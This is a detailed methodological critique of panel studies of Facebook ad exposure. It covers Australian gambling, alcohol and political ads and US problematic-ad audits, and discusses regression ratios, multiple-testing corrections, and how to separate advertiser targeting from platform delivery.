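The baseline rate is for a woman aged 25 to 34 with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job, an income of A$156,000 or more and no preferred party. These are the reference groups for each trait, and they have a ratio of 1. Each ratio is an *incidence rate ratio* (IRR), which is one group's expected rate of gambling ads divided by the reference group's, with the other measured traits held fixed.

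Suppose gambling ads make up 0.5 per cent of the ads this baseline woman sees. In a week with 40 ads, she should see 0.2 gambling ads on average. The estimated ratio for men is 2.25, so a man with the same other traits should see 0.45. The ratio for job seekers is 2.89, so a man who is also looking for work should see 1.3.

The total number of ads is an *offset*, which means that the researchers assume its effect instead of estimating it: a person who sees twice as many ads is expected to see twice as many gambling ads. The IRR therefore compares gambling's share of the ads people see, not the number of gambling ads they see. If job seekers saw twice as many ads in total as full-time workers, a ratio of 2.89 would mean they saw about 5.8 times as many gambling ads a week. The ratio also doesn't measure a person's chance of seeing at least one gambling ad.

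The simplest model for counts is the Poisson, in which the variance equals the mean. It fits when every ad has the same small chance of being for gambling, but the panel's gambling ads were bunched, with none in most weeks and several in a few. Men saw an average of 0.58 gambling ads a week. A Poisson model with that mean predicts at least one in 44 per cent of weeks, but men saw at least one in only 23 per cent.

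Chen and colleagues used a *negative binomial* model, which allows for this with an extra parameter, α:

variance = mean + α × mean²

When α is 0, this is the Poisson model. An α of about 5.5 reproduces the men's 23 per cent and makes the variance about four times the mean. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, not the team's own estimate. A Poisson model would understate the variance, so its intervals would be too narrow.

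The choice between the two models matters less here because the team also *clustered* the standard errors by user. Clustering accounts for the similarity between one person's weeks, and it also corrects the intervals when the assumed variance is wrong. The negative binomial still gives less weight than the other model to weeks in which it predicts many gambling ads, so fitting both would be a useful check on the influence of heavy viewers.

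The regression estimates the logarithm of each ratio, and the 95 per cent interval comes from that logarithm:

interval = exp(log of the ratio ± 1.96 × standard error)

For job seekers, the logarithm of the estimate is 1.06 and its standard error is 0.40, which gives an interval from 1.32 to 6.33. The ends of the interval are the estimate divided and multiplied by about 2.2.

Ali and colleagues' coefficients for the US panel are in percentage points of ad share, so they are not directly comparable with the Australian ratios.

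### The adjusted ratios

The table gives the main results from the September 2025 version of the Australian study, with the number of people in each group.

| Category | Group (people) | Reference group | IRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Men (554) | Women | 2.25 | 1.63 to 3.10 |
| Gambling | Left school before Year 12 (45) | Bachelor's degree | 2.48 | 1.28 to 4.80 |
| Gambling | Job seekers (34) | Full-time workers | 2.89 | 1.32 to 6.33 |
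| Gambling | Unemployed, not looking (41) | Full-time workers | 2.02 | 1.02 to 3.97 |
| Politics | Men (554) | Women | 1.63 | 1.32 to 2.02 |
| Politics | Postgraduates (315) | Bachelor's degree | 1.43 | 1.15 to 1.78 |
| Politics | Labor supporters (331) | No party | 1.51 | 1.14 to 2.00 |
| Politics | Greens supporters (315) | No party | 1.49 | 1.15 to 1.92 |
| Politics | Aged 55 to 64 (152) | Aged 25 to 34 | 1.54 | 1.12 to 2.12 |
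| Politics | Job seekers (34) | Full-time workers | 1.84 | 1.08 to 3.12 |
| Alcohol | Men (554) | Women | 2.19 | 1.64 to 2.92 |
| Alcohol | Aged 65 to 74 (158) | Aged 25 to 34 | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.73 |
| Alcohol | Aged 75 and over (52) | Aged 25 to 34 | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.52 |
| Education and careers | Aged 18 to 24 (113) | Aged 25 to 34 | 1.88 | 1.45 to 2.45 |
| Education and careers | Postgraduates (315) | Bachelor's degree | 1.35 | 1.16 to 1.56 |
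| Education and careers | Part-time workers (199) | Full-time workers | 1.29 | 1.06 to 1.56 |
| Education and careers | Job seekers (34) | Full-time workers | 1.49 | 1.00 to 2.23 |
| Education and careers | Retired people (224) | Full-time workers | 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.99 |

The gender gaps are the best supported, because each is based on hundreds of people and even the lower ends of the intervals are well above 1. For alcohol, the only other significant differences are the low rates among older people.

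The results for income and gambling ads are harder to interpret because the ratios do not rise as income falls. Five brackets have ratios of about 2 relative to the top bracket, which Chen and colleagues describe as consistent with greater delivery to people with fewer economic resources. But the highest of the five ratios, 2.19, is for people earning A$104,000 to A$155,999, and the two lowest brackets do not differ significantly from the top one.

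The team concludes that there is no sign of systematic exclusion from education and career opportunities. That reasonably summarizes the significant results, but the panel could have missed a moderate exclusion. The interval for job seekers is so wide that a shortfall would have been significant only if the share of these ads among all the ads they saw had been about a third lower.

In a 2026 version of the paper, the team treats this audit as preliminary analysis and focuses on what ads reveal about the people who see them. The evidence suits that purpose better, because a privacy risk requires only that ads correlate with traits, while a claim about job seekers requires a reliable estimate for a group of 34.

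### What the adjustment changes

For five of these comparisons, the next table sets the adjusted ratio beside the raw ratio of the two groups' average intensities.

| Category | Groups compared | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Men to women | 1.93 | 2.25 |
| Gambling | Job seekers to full-time workers | 3.68 | 2.89 |
| Alcohol | Men to women | 2.17 | 2.19 |
| Politics | Men to women | 1.61 | 1.63 |
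| Politics | Job seekers to full-time workers | 2.52 | 1.84 |

The adjustment divides by the total number of ads and also holds the other five traits fixed, and the published figures do not separate the two effects. After the adjustment, the gender ratios for alcohol and politics barely change, and the ratio for gambling rises. The men in the panel therefore did not see more gambling ads simply because they saw more ads of every kind, an explanation that the weekly averages alone could not rule out.

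Both ratios for job seekers fall, by a factor of 1.3 for gambling and 1.4 for politics, but most of the gambling gap remains. The ratios could have fallen because job seekers saw 30 to 40 per cent more ads in total than full-time workers, or because the groups differ in age, income or schooling.

The schooling gap should be left out of this comparison because its raw and adjusted ratios use different reference groups. The raw ratio of 4.76 compares early school leavers with postgraduates, while the adjusted ratio of 2.48 compares early school leavers with people who have a bachelor's degree. The difference between the ratios therefore does not measure the effect of the controls.

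A pattern can disappear after adjustment for other traits, as with age and political ads. People aged 75 and over saw the most political ads per week, but they do not appear among the significant results. They may have seen more ads of every kind, or party preference and retirement may explain the difference. The group also had only 52 people, so a real gap could have fallen short of significance.

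The model also doesn't account for when people saw the ads. Political advertising surges before an election, and people joined and left the panel at different times. Suppose political ads are 10 per cent of everyone's ads in the weeks before the May 2022 election and 2 per cent otherwise. If 40 per cent of the job seekers' recorded ads come from those weeks, and 10 per cent of the full-time workers' ads do, the political shares are 5.2 and 2.8 per cent. The ratio is 1.86, about the same as the published 1.84, although both groups see the same share of political ads in any given week. There is no evidence that the job seekers' records are concentrated in those weeks, but adding a term for each week to the model would settle whether timing explains the ratio.

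### Why more weeks do not replace more people

The panel covers about 100 weeks, so even 34 job seekers can supply more than a thousand rows of data. Those rows contain much less information than a thousand separate people would, because a man who sees betting ads this week will probably see them next week too. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that the rows are worth:

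effective observations = people × weeks each ÷ (1 + (weeks each − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike one person's weeks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The next table assumes a correlation of 0.3.

| People | Weeks each | Rows | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 40 | 1,360 | 107 |
| 34 | 80 | 2,720 | 110 |
| 68 | 40 | 2,720 | 214 |

Recording the same people for twice as long adds almost nothing, while recruiting twice as many doubles the information.

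Clustering by user accounts for this, and without it the intervals in the Australian study would be far too narrow. However, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, explains that the method allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster, here one person, but assumes independence between clusters. A national election campaign or a football final affects many participants in the same week, so their records are not fully independent. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when few clusters have the trait in question, or when some clusters are much larger than others. Both problems could affect the results for job seekers, since there are only 34 of them and they probably contributed very different numbers of weeks.

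Small groups create a further problem when researchers report only significant results. With a standard error of 0.40, an estimated ratio for job seekers must be at least 2.2 to be significant. If the true ratio were 1.5, the study would have about a one in six chance of finding a significant excess, and any significant excess it found would overstate the true ratio. So the published 2.89 is more likely to be too high than too low. The men's ratio needed to reach only about 1.4, which leaves much less room for exaggeration.

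The assumption that ratios multiply is also hard to check in small groups. Under the model, a job seeker who left school early sees gambling ads at 7.2 times the rate of an otherwise similar full-time worker with a bachelor's degree (2.48 × 2.89). If schooling and employment were unrelated in the panel, it would include only about two job seekers who left school early.

### Women in the top income bracket

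The combined effect of two traits can differ from the product of their separate ratios. Researchers test for this by adding an *interaction*, which lets the ratio for one trait vary with another. Chen and colleagues added interactions between gender and income and found that, in the top income bracket, men's rate of gambling ads was 16.87 times women's, with an interval from 6.37 to 44.65.

The same model supports a more ordinary explanation for that number than gambling companies pursuing rich men. The model gives each bracket of women a ratio relative to women in the top bracket, and the other two columns below are approximations calculated from the published figures. The table omits three brackets for which the team did not publish all the necessary figures.

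| Income (A$) | Women, relative to top-bracket women | Men, relative to top-bracket men | Men, relative to women in the same bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156,000 or more | 1 | 1 | 16.9 |
| 104,000–155,999 | 26.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 65,000–77,999 | 12.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 52,000–64,999 | 12.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 41,600–51,999 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 33,800–41,599 | 18.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 26,000–33,799 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
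| 20,800–25,999 | 21.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1–15,599 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Men in the top bracket saw gambling ads about as often as other men, or somewhat less often. Women in the top bracket saw almost none, so every other group of women looks heavily exposed by comparison.

The top income bracket has 77 people. If the share of women is the same as in the whole panel, about 27 of them are women, though the actual number is probably lower because fewer high earners are women. Women in the panel averaged 0.30 gambling ads a week. If women in other brackets saw ads at that rate and women in the top bracket saw them at a twelfth of it, each woman in the top bracket would see one gambling ad about every 40 weeks.

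The result could have been very different if one more woman in the sample had liked betting. If 25 women were each active for 40 weeks and each saw one gambling ad in that time, they would see 25 ads in total. If one of them instead saw an ad every week, the total would be 64, and the gender ratio in the top bracket would fall from 16.87 to about 6.6. The published interval only just includes that value.

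This weak reference group also affects the simpler model, whose five significant income results for gambling all compare a bracket with the same 77 people. If women in the top bracket saw few gambling ads by chance, all five ratios would be too high, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. A larger middle bracket would make a better reference group, or the researchers could treat income as a single scale and estimate one slope.

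For politics, the pattern is reversed. The gender gap is about twice as large in two income brackets as in the top one, with ratios of 2.13 (1.10 to 4.13) and 2.37 (1.03 to 5.46). Chen and colleagues conclude that gender gaps widen at specific income levels. However, the two brackets (A$33,800 to A$41,599 and A$104,000 to A$155,999) are far apart, and nothing obvious connects them. There are eleven brackets to compare with the top one, so two results at this level of significance could easily be chance.

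Adding interactions can also change results for other traits. People aged 18 to 24 are not among the significant gambling results in the simpler model, but they have a ratio of 1.78 (1.10 to 2.87) when the model includes an interaction between gender and income. A finding that appears in only one of two reasonable versions of a model needs more support before anyone relies on it.

### Counting the tests

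Chen and colleagues publish only the coefficients that are significant at the 5 per cent level, so readers need to know how many comparisons the team made to judge them. Each model compares one gender, six age ranges, eleven income brackets, three education levels, four employment statuses and four party preferences with their reference groups, not counting people who declined to answer or whose gender was neither male nor female. That makes 29 comparisons for each ad category and 116 for all four.

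If no group differed from any other, about 6 of the 116 tests would still be significant by chance (116 × 0.05). The team reports 33 significant results, so most of them probably reflect real differences in the panel. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. The results most likely to be flukes are the nine with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, which include those for retired people and for job seekers in education and careers.

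The study mentions no correction for multiple testing. One common method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ali and colleagues used when they tested whether participants disliked some kinds of ads more than others. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests

That result and all those ranked above it remain significant. This is meant to keep false positives to no more than 5 per cent of the significant results, on average.

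Applied to the Australian study's 116 comparisons, the procedure keeps 12 of the 33 findings:

| Category | Findings that remain significant |
|---|---|
| Gambling | Men |
| Politics | Men, postgraduates, Labor supporters, Greens supporters, two income brackets |
| Alcohol | Men, people aged 65 to 74, people aged 75 and over |
| Education and careers | People aged 18 to 24, postgraduates |

The two most worrying findings, that early school leavers and job seekers see gambling ads at higher rates, are no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their p-values are 0.007 and 0.008, but the thresholds for their ranks are about 0.006 and 0.007. Correcting only for the 29 gambling comparisons gives the same result.

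This correction is arguably too strict for those two groups. Low education and unemployment are known risk factors for gambling harm, so a researcher could have named both groups before looking at the data and run two tests instead of 29. The finding for job seekers also gets some support from a separate group of 41 people who are unemployed and not looking for work, whose ratio is 2.02. Averaging the two unemployed groups, with more weight for the more precise estimate, gives a ratio of about 2.4 and an interval from 1.4 to 3.9. That calculation treats the groups as independent, although they share a reference group, and the decision to combine them came after the results were known. Even so, the evidence that people out of work see proportionally more gambling ads is better than the evidence for job seekers alone, while the finding for early school leavers has no similar support from a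 second group.

Readers cannot do this calculation for the interactions, because Chen and colleagues do not say how many they tried. They describe the interactions as "screened", meaning that they selected which ones to include.

Publishing only significant coefficients also prevents readers from distinguishing a small difference from an uncertain one. Coalition supporters do not appear in the politics results. Their rate might be very close to that of people with no preferred party, or it might be twice as high but not significant because there are only 28 of them and the interval is too wide. Ali and colleagues print every coefficient. In their table, Asian participants' share of problematic ads is 0.2 percentage points below white participants', with an interval from 4 points lower to 4 points higher. Readers can see that the estimate is close to zero but too uncertain to rule out a large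 gap in either direction.

### When a control hides the gap

Adding traits to a regression does not always improve it. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite errors. *Omitted-variable bias* comes from leaving out something relevant, and the Australian model may have this bias because it leaves out the calendar. *Included-variable bias* comes from holding fixed something that is part of the disparity.

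A case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1971 illustrates the second error. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. A regression that compared Black and white employees with the same schooling would have found a smaller gap in promotions, even though the diploma rule kept Black employees out.

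Holding income fixed can hide a gender gap in who sees an ad. Suppose an ad for a senior job goes only to people earning more than A$104,000, a group that includes 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. Men are twice as likely to see the ad, but the gap disappears when we compare men and women in the same income bracket, because they are equally likely to see it. If the question is whether women hear about the job, the raw ratio of 2 is the right answer and the adjusted ratio of 1 is misleading.

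Schooling and unemployment are linked in a similar way. Suppose gambling ads are 3 per cent of the ads that job seekers see and 1 per cent of those that everyone else sees, whatever their education. If 30 per cent of early school leavers and 5 per cent of graduates are looking for work, the average share is 1.6 per cent for early school leavers and 1.1 per cent for graduates. The share for early school leavers is 45 per cent higher, but a model that holds employment fixed would give a ratio of 1. The Australian model holds both employment and income fixed, so its ratio of 2.48 may leave out part of the difference that a regulator would care about.

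The offset creates the same problem, because dividing by the total number of ads leaves out any extra gambling ads that people without work see by spending more time on Facebook.

Researchers could show how their choices affect each ratio by publishing several versions of it: unadjusted, adjusted for age and gender only, and adjusted for everything in the full model, each with and without the offset. If the gap in gambling ads between early school leavers and other people shrank sharply when employment was added to the model, that would suggest that early school leavers see more of these ads partly because more of them are out of work.

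Jung and colleagues propose a different solution, which they applied to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. They used everything the police had recorded to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared how often the police searched people of different races who had the same estimated chance. This method holds a trait fixed only to the extent that the trait helps predict whether someone is carrying a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated chance, and the gap was substantially larger than in a standard regression with all the controls.

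Their method requires a legitimate and measurable purpose for the decision. For a job ad, that might be the chance that a person is qualified and would apply, which the Australian panel does not record. Gambling ads are harder to handle because a bookmaker's purpose is to find people who will bet. Comparing only people with the same chance of betting would hide any extra ads that go to problem gamblers.

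## Telling apart advertiser targeting, platform delivery and audience composition

If a panel records more gambling ads for young men than for young women, it is tempting to conclude that somebody aimed the ads at young men. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Young men in the panel saw more gambling ads than young women did.
2. The young men and women in the panel resemble those outside it.
3. The gap remains among men and women with the same income, schooling, employment and other measured traits.
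4. Therefore somebody aimed gambling ads at young men.

Mislabelled ads, unrepresentative volunteers and unmeasured traits can undermine the first three statements. Even if all three statements were true, the conclusion would follow only if we also assumed that a gap between people with the same measured traits could only result from someone's intent.

### Three causes, one set of data

The table describes three hypothetical scenarios in which that assumption does not always hold. In all three, young men and young women with identical questionnaire answers see 100 ads a week.

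| Cause of the gap | What happens | Gambling ads, young men | Gambling ads, young women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers pick young men | Campaigns open to all adults give everyone 2 gambling ads a week. Campaigns open only to young men give them 2 more. | 4 | 2 |
| The platform learns that young men click | Every campaign is open to all adults. Young men click twice as often, so gambling ads win twice as many of their auctions. | 4 | 2 |
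| Young men are online when the ads run | Gambling ads run only on Saturdays, when they make up 10 per cent of everyone's ads. Young men see 40 of their 100 ads on Saturdays, and young women see 20. | 4 | 2 |

A regression on the panel's data would give a ratio of 2 in every case. A panel of a million people would estimate that ratio more precisely but would not reveal its cause. Statisticians call this an *identification problem* because several explanations predict the same data, so more of the same data cannot distinguish them.

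Collecting a different kind of data can sometimes help distinguish advertiser targeting, platform delivery and audience composition. If the plugin saves the time of each ad, researchers can look only at ads shown on Saturdays, and a gap caused by timing will disappear. If it saves the advertisers' targeting criteria, researchers can see which campaigns were open only to young men. But the plugin cannot record the platform's predictions.

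How to close the gap depends on its cause. A ban on targeting gambling ads by age and gender would work only if advertisers are choosing to target young men, and spreading the ads across the week only if the gap comes from when they run.

### "Targeting" in the Australian study

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot definitively distinguish" between advertisers' strategies, the platform's optimisation and feedback from users' engagement. They write that separating these would require platform data that independent researchers could not get.

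The rest of the paper is less careful, describing "heightened targeting" of gambling ads toward vulnerable people and a "potentially predatory dynamic" in which the platform's optimisation may be exploiting known risk factors for gambling harm. The paper defines "inappropriate targeting" as disproportionate exposure, which does not formally accuse anyone of aiming the ads, but most readers will take "targeting" to mean that somebody chose the group. The claim about exploitation is hedged with "potentially" and "may", but it concerns mechanism, which exposure figures cannot support.

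Men saw both alcohol and gambling ads at just over twice women's rate, but Chen and colleagues interpret the two skews differently. They attribute the alcohol skew to audience interest, but treat gambling as a separate case because its skew also follows known risk factors, such as unemployment. That is a good reason to worry more about gambling ads, but it is not evidence of who caused the skew. If unemployed people in the panel were more interested in betting, audience interest could explain the gambling figures too.

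The 2026 version replaces "predatory" with "heightened exposure", which the data do support. The election-ad study *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* likewise used the term "audience exposure" for Meta's demographic figures from the start, because they describe who received an ad and not necessarily whom the advertiser wanted to reach.

### Looking only at ads open to everyone

The best attempt to separate the causes with panel data comes from Ali and colleagues, whose extension recorded the ads along with the advertisers' targeting criteria, using the data behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature. Earlier research had found that these explanations gave only one criterion per ad, but the team found that the system had changed, with more than one interest listed for 62.7 per cent of the ads targeted by interest.

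| Targeting used | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Age | 49.7% |
| Interests | 26.9% |
| Custom audiences, including lookalikes | 25.6% |
| Gender | 12.1% |
| None (all US adults) | 21.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because an ad can use several kinds of targeting. Only about one ad in eight targeted by gender, so explicit gender targeting is unlikely to explain most of the gender gap. However, other criteria, such as interests, can also separate men from women.

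The researchers then entered each ad's criteria into Facebook's advertising system, which estimated how many people an ad with those criteria could reach in a month. The estimate for all US adults was 267 million. The system gave no estimates for ads that used custom audiences, because only the owner of a custom audience can see its size.

| Category | Median eligible audience (millions) | Share of all US adults on Facebook |
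|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 168.2 | 63% |
| Sensitive: financial | 153.9 | 58% |
| Neutral | 117.9 | 44% |
| Healthcare | 83.4 | 31% |
| Potentially prohibited | 82.6 | 31% |
| Sensitive: other | 49.9 | 19% |
| Opportunity | 36.8 | 14% |

Ali and colleagues reason correctly that a larger eligible audience leaves more of the choice to Facebook, but the differences in audience size matter less than they seem to because Facebook makes most of the selection either way. If an ad's budget pays for reaching 10,000 people, Facebook picks about one eligible person in 17,000 for the typical clickbait ad and one in 3,700 for the typical opportunity ad. Audience size also doesn't show who is in the audience, since 37 million people could be half women or all women.

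The team also found that advertisers included older people in their targeting more often for clickbait, deceptive and financial ads than for neutral ads. They take this as evidence that advertisers use age targeting to find older people for clickbait and scams. These advertisers may also just exclude fewer people of any age, which would fit the large audiences for clickbait and financial ads.

The strongest test uses only ads with *default targeting*, where the advertiser left the audience set to all US adults. Everyone in the panel was eligible for all of these ads, so the advertisers' criteria cannot have caused any gap in who saw them. For each participant, the team calculated the share of these ads that fell into each category, then fitted the same linear model as before.

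The next table compares the gaps, in percentage points. The last column is an estimate of the gap in all the other ads, calculated from the published figures:

gap in other ads = (gap in all ads − 0.21 × gap in default-targeted ads) ÷ 0.79

It assumes that default-targeted ads were 21 per cent of what everyone saw.

| Category | Group | All ads | Default-targeted ads (95% interval) | Other ads, estimated |
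|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problematic | Born before 1980 | +5.1 | +7.7 (2 to 13) | +4.4 |
| All problematic | Women | −6.4 | −5.9 (−11 to −1) | −6.5 |
| Sensitive: financial | Women | −4.5 | −4.6 (−9 to 0) | −4.5 |
| Clickbait | Born before 1980 | +1.7 | +4.1 (2 to 6) | +1.1 |
| Clickbait | Black participants | +1.3 | +1.1 (−2 to 4) | +1.4 |
| Deceptive | Hispanic participants | +0.5 | +2.8 (1 to 5) | −0.1 |

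The age and gender gaps both persisted among the default-targeted ads, which suggests that advertisers' criteria don't fully explain them. The age gap in clickbait was larger among these ads than among the rest. We would expect the reverse if it came mainly from clickbait advertisers selecting older people.

The gender result depends partly on whether we measure the gap in percentage points or in relative terms. For the model's baseline participant, a young white man without a degree, problematic ads made up 12 per cent of all ads and 19.1 per cent of default-targeted ads, for which advertisers set no criteria. Being a woman lowers the share by about 6 points in either case, which is a reduction of 53 per cent among all ads but only 31 per cent among default-targeted ads. The relative gap was smaller when advertisers set no criteria, so their criteria may account for some of it.

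These results do not apply to the Australian gambling figures. In the US study's "sensitive: other" category, which includes gambling, women's share of default-targeted ads was 0.4 points higher than men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ads in this category had narrow audiences, and as many as a quarter used lookalike audiences, which suggests that advertisers' choices matter more for these ads than for clickbait. Chen and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on their panel.

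### The advertiser's influence on untargeted ads

An advertiser who sets no audience criteria still makes other choices that affect who sees the ad. Ali and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the skews in the default-targeted ads are "purely" due to the platform's optimisation.

An ad's content can affect who sees it. A razor ad that pictures a bearded man will probably attract more clicks from men, and the platform will then show it to more men. The advertiser chose the picture and the platform chose to reward clicks, so both contributed to the skew. Paired-ad experiments can measure the effect of content by changing only the picture, but a panel records just the ads that advertisers chose to run.

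The advertiser also chooses which result the platform should optimize for. Jon Loomer's *A Guide to Meta Ads Targeting in 2026* reports that when he runs ads to collect leads (contact details of possible customers), Meta spends a high percentage of his budget on people aged 65 and over because they supply leads cheaply, although he finds these leads to be of low quality. Many dubious advertisers also want contact details. If they choose the same goal, their ads could reach mostly older people even if they never select an age. This is one marketer's experience, but it offers a plausible explanation for part of the age gap in the US panel.

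Budgets and bids matter too, and the researchers could not see either. They reply that they compared shares of each participant's own ads, and so compared advertisers in the same "budget-class". Using shares prevents heavy Facebook users from looking overexposed, but it does not remove the effect of prices. Suppose a clickbait ad is worth 3 cents in every auction, for every user. Other advertisers want younger people more, so a rival ad is worth more than 3 cents in 80 per cent of auctions for younger users and 60 per cent of auctions for older users. The clickbait ad wins the remaining 20 per cent and 40 per cent. It therefore makes up twice as large a share of the ads older people see, although its advertiser chose no age group and the platform predicted the same response from everyone.

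Corpus and Koenecke cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads for science and technology careers reached more men than women because women cost more to reach. In a case like that, the skew comes largely from other advertisers, so attributing it only to the advertiser who placed the ad or to the platform would overlook their role.

### Past clicks and past targeting

The platform's predictions also depend on past events. Ali and colleagues note that advertisers' targeting and the platform's delivery may together create a feedback loop. Earlier ads that were not default-targeted could therefore skew the delivery of a default-targeted ad.

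Suppose older and younger people would both click on a certain kind of ad 2 per cent of the time. Advertisers have mostly targeted older people, so the platform has shown these ads 1,000 times to older users, who clicked 20 times, and only 50 times to younger users. There is about a one in three chance that none of those 50 showings led to a click. A crude system would then estimate younger users' click rate at zero and stop showing them such ads, so it would never get the clicks that could correct the estimate. A new advertiser who targeted all adults with this kind of ad would reach mostly older people.

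Real systems are less crude. They learn from many kinds of behaviour and can show some ads to users they know little about. But the example shows why we cannot use today's default-targeted ads to infer how the platform would behave if advertisers had never targeted anyone.

Even when default targeting makes everyone eligible for the same ads, real differences between the groups can also remain. Older people in the panel may have clicked on more clickbait before the study began, or changed their ad settings less often. The researchers could not see participants' full ad preferences, though they cite earlier estimates that only 10 to 19 per cent of users adjust them.

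The test can only separate the effect of the advertisers' disclosed audience criteria from the effect of everything else, but this is enough to rule out the explanation that advertisers pick older people and the platform just carries out their instructions.

### When a gap loses or gains significance

The results for Black and Hispanic participants are much weaker than those for age and gender. Ali and colleagues write that Black participants saw a higher share of clickbait "only when targeted by advertisers", because the gap was significant among all ads but not among default-targeted ones. But the estimate only fell from 1.3 points to 1.1. The main change was a wider interval, which is usual when researchers discard about four fifths of their data.

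To show that this gap depends on advertisers' criteria, the team would have to find a smaller gap among default-targeted ads than among the others. The estimated gap is 1.1 points among default-targeted ads and about 1.4 points among the others, but the data are far too imprecise to distinguish them. The true gap among default-targeted ads could be zero, or twice as large as the gap among all ads.

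For Hispanic participants, a gap in deceptive ads appeared only in the default-targeted subset. This is consistent with the result for all ads. The subset made up 21 per cent of the ads, so its 2.8-point gap adds about 0.6 points to the overall gap, which roughly matches the 0.5 points that the team found. Deceptive ads outside the subset could have gone equally to Hispanic and other participants, which would have diluted the difference in the full set.

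But the finding is based on 16 Hispanic participants. The average participant had roughly 50 coded ads with default targeting, and someone who barely met the 30-ad threshold for being active would have had about six. If one of those six was deceptive, that person's share would be 17 per cent. Three such people could account for the whole 2.8-point gap, even if the other 13 saw deceptive ads at the same rate as everyone else. As in the analysis of all ads, about two results would reach significance by chance even if no groups differed. The result justifies recruiting more Hispanic participants, but it is weak evidence that Facebook's system directs scams to Hispanic people in general.

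Researchers could enlarge the sample of ads from the same panel, particularly for gender comparisons, by including some ads that do not use default targeting. For example, an ad open to everyone aged 25 to 54, with no other criteria, allows a fair comparison of men and women in that age range. Ads targeted by interest would still have to be excluded, because the panel data do not include the interests Facebook assigned to each person.

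### Automated audiences in 2026

The US panel finished collecting data in September 2022. Since then, Meta's systems have taken over much of the audience selection that advertisers used to do.

According to Meta, an advertiser using the default Advantage+ audience setting can set a strict minimum age only between 18 and 25 and cannot set a strict maximum. A bookmaker who wants to reach only men aged 18 to 34 has to turn the setting off.

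Turning it off restores strict limits on age and gender, but usually not on interests. Jon Loomer explains that for 11 of the most common performance goals, Meta treats chosen interests only as suggestions, whatever the advertiser does. For nine goals, the same applies to lookalike audiences. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* calls this "enforced automation". Jon Loomer's *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)* reports that expansion beyond the chosen interests was mandatory for some goals at first, and that Meta added link clicks and landing page views to those goals in 2024.

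Advertisers therefore still control location and can insist on an age range or gender, but they have lost most of their ability to restrict an ad to people with a given interest. It is harder to establish how many advertisers leave the automatic settings on. Marketing Dive reported in 2025 that Meta's end-to-end AI advertising tools, including the Advantage+ suite, were bringing in more than $60 billion a year. Meta (2026) gives total revenue of $47.5 billion for the second quarter of 2025, a rate of about $190 billion a year, so the tools accounted for roughly a third of revenue. Their share of ads could be different, and the suite does more than choose audiences.

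More automation should make the default-targeting test easier to run, because more ads are open to nearly everyone, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. If a bookmaker suggests young men as an audience and the ad reaches mostly young men, the suggestion may have affected delivery, or the platform may have ignored it and shown the ad to the same people anyway. Jon Loomer says that Meta gives advertisers no way to tell how much a suggestion matters. Researchers will blame advertisers too much if they count suggestions as targeting, and may blame them too little if they ignore suggestions.

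Advertisers' own customer data make targeting and delivery even harder to tell apart. Jon Loomer also points out that Meta favours people who have dealt with the advertiser before, such as visitors to its website, even if the advertiser does not ask for them. A gambling ad with no audience criteria can therefore go mainly to people who already gamble.

### Data that would separate the causes

Most of the missing information is in the platforms' own records:

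| Data | What researchers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Make-up of each ad's eligible audience by age, gender and other traits | How much of the skew the advertiser's criteria created |
| When each group was online, and how many ad slots it had | How much came from time and volume of use |
| Auction logs with every bid, prediction and quality score | Whether an ad lost because of a low prediction or a strong rival |
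| Predicted and actual click rates for each group | Whether the platform exaggerated real differences in behaviour |
| Advertisers' goals, budgets, suggestions and bid adjustments | Which choices the advertiser made outside the audience criteria |

Outsiders may be able to get part of the first item themselves. The researchers who asked Facebook how many people each ad could reach could also have asked for separate figures for men and women. That would not work for race or custom audiences.

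Auction logs would be the most valuable data, because researchers could use them to rerun auctions under different conditions. They could give men and women the same predicted click rates, leave all bids unchanged and see how much of the gap disappeared. They could then repeat the test with rival bids set equal for men and women.

Even so, it would not always be possible to give each cause its own share of the difference. Suppose the fishing tackle shop's ad is again competing for Ben and Ana, and is worth 5 cents in Ben's auction and 3 cents in Ana's because of their predicted click rates. The best rival ad is worth 4 cents for Ben and 6 cents for Ana, so only Ben sees the tackle ad. If Ana's predicted click rate rose to match Ben's, the tackle ad would be worth 5 cents and still lose to the 6-cent rival. If the rival ad's value fell to 4 cents instead, the tackle ad would still lose because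 it would be worth only 3 cents. Ana sees the tackle ad only if both change, so her not seeing it can't be divided into a percentage due to prediction and a percentage due to competition.

The logs also wouldn't show why two groups click at different rates. To find out whether the difference comes from earlier exposure, the platform would have to show some ads at random, regardless of its predictions, and compare the responses.

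Changes in a platform's rules can sometimes substitute for its internal data. Chen and colleagues mention that in 2022 Meta removed targeting options related to political beliefs, health causes, sexual orientation and religious practices. If a gap in exposure to political ads between supporters of different parties had depended on those options, it should have shrunk afterwards, unless advertisers found other interests to target that worked as well. The Australian panel is poorly suited to this test because it was still small in early 2022, but a panel already running before the next such change could carry it out.

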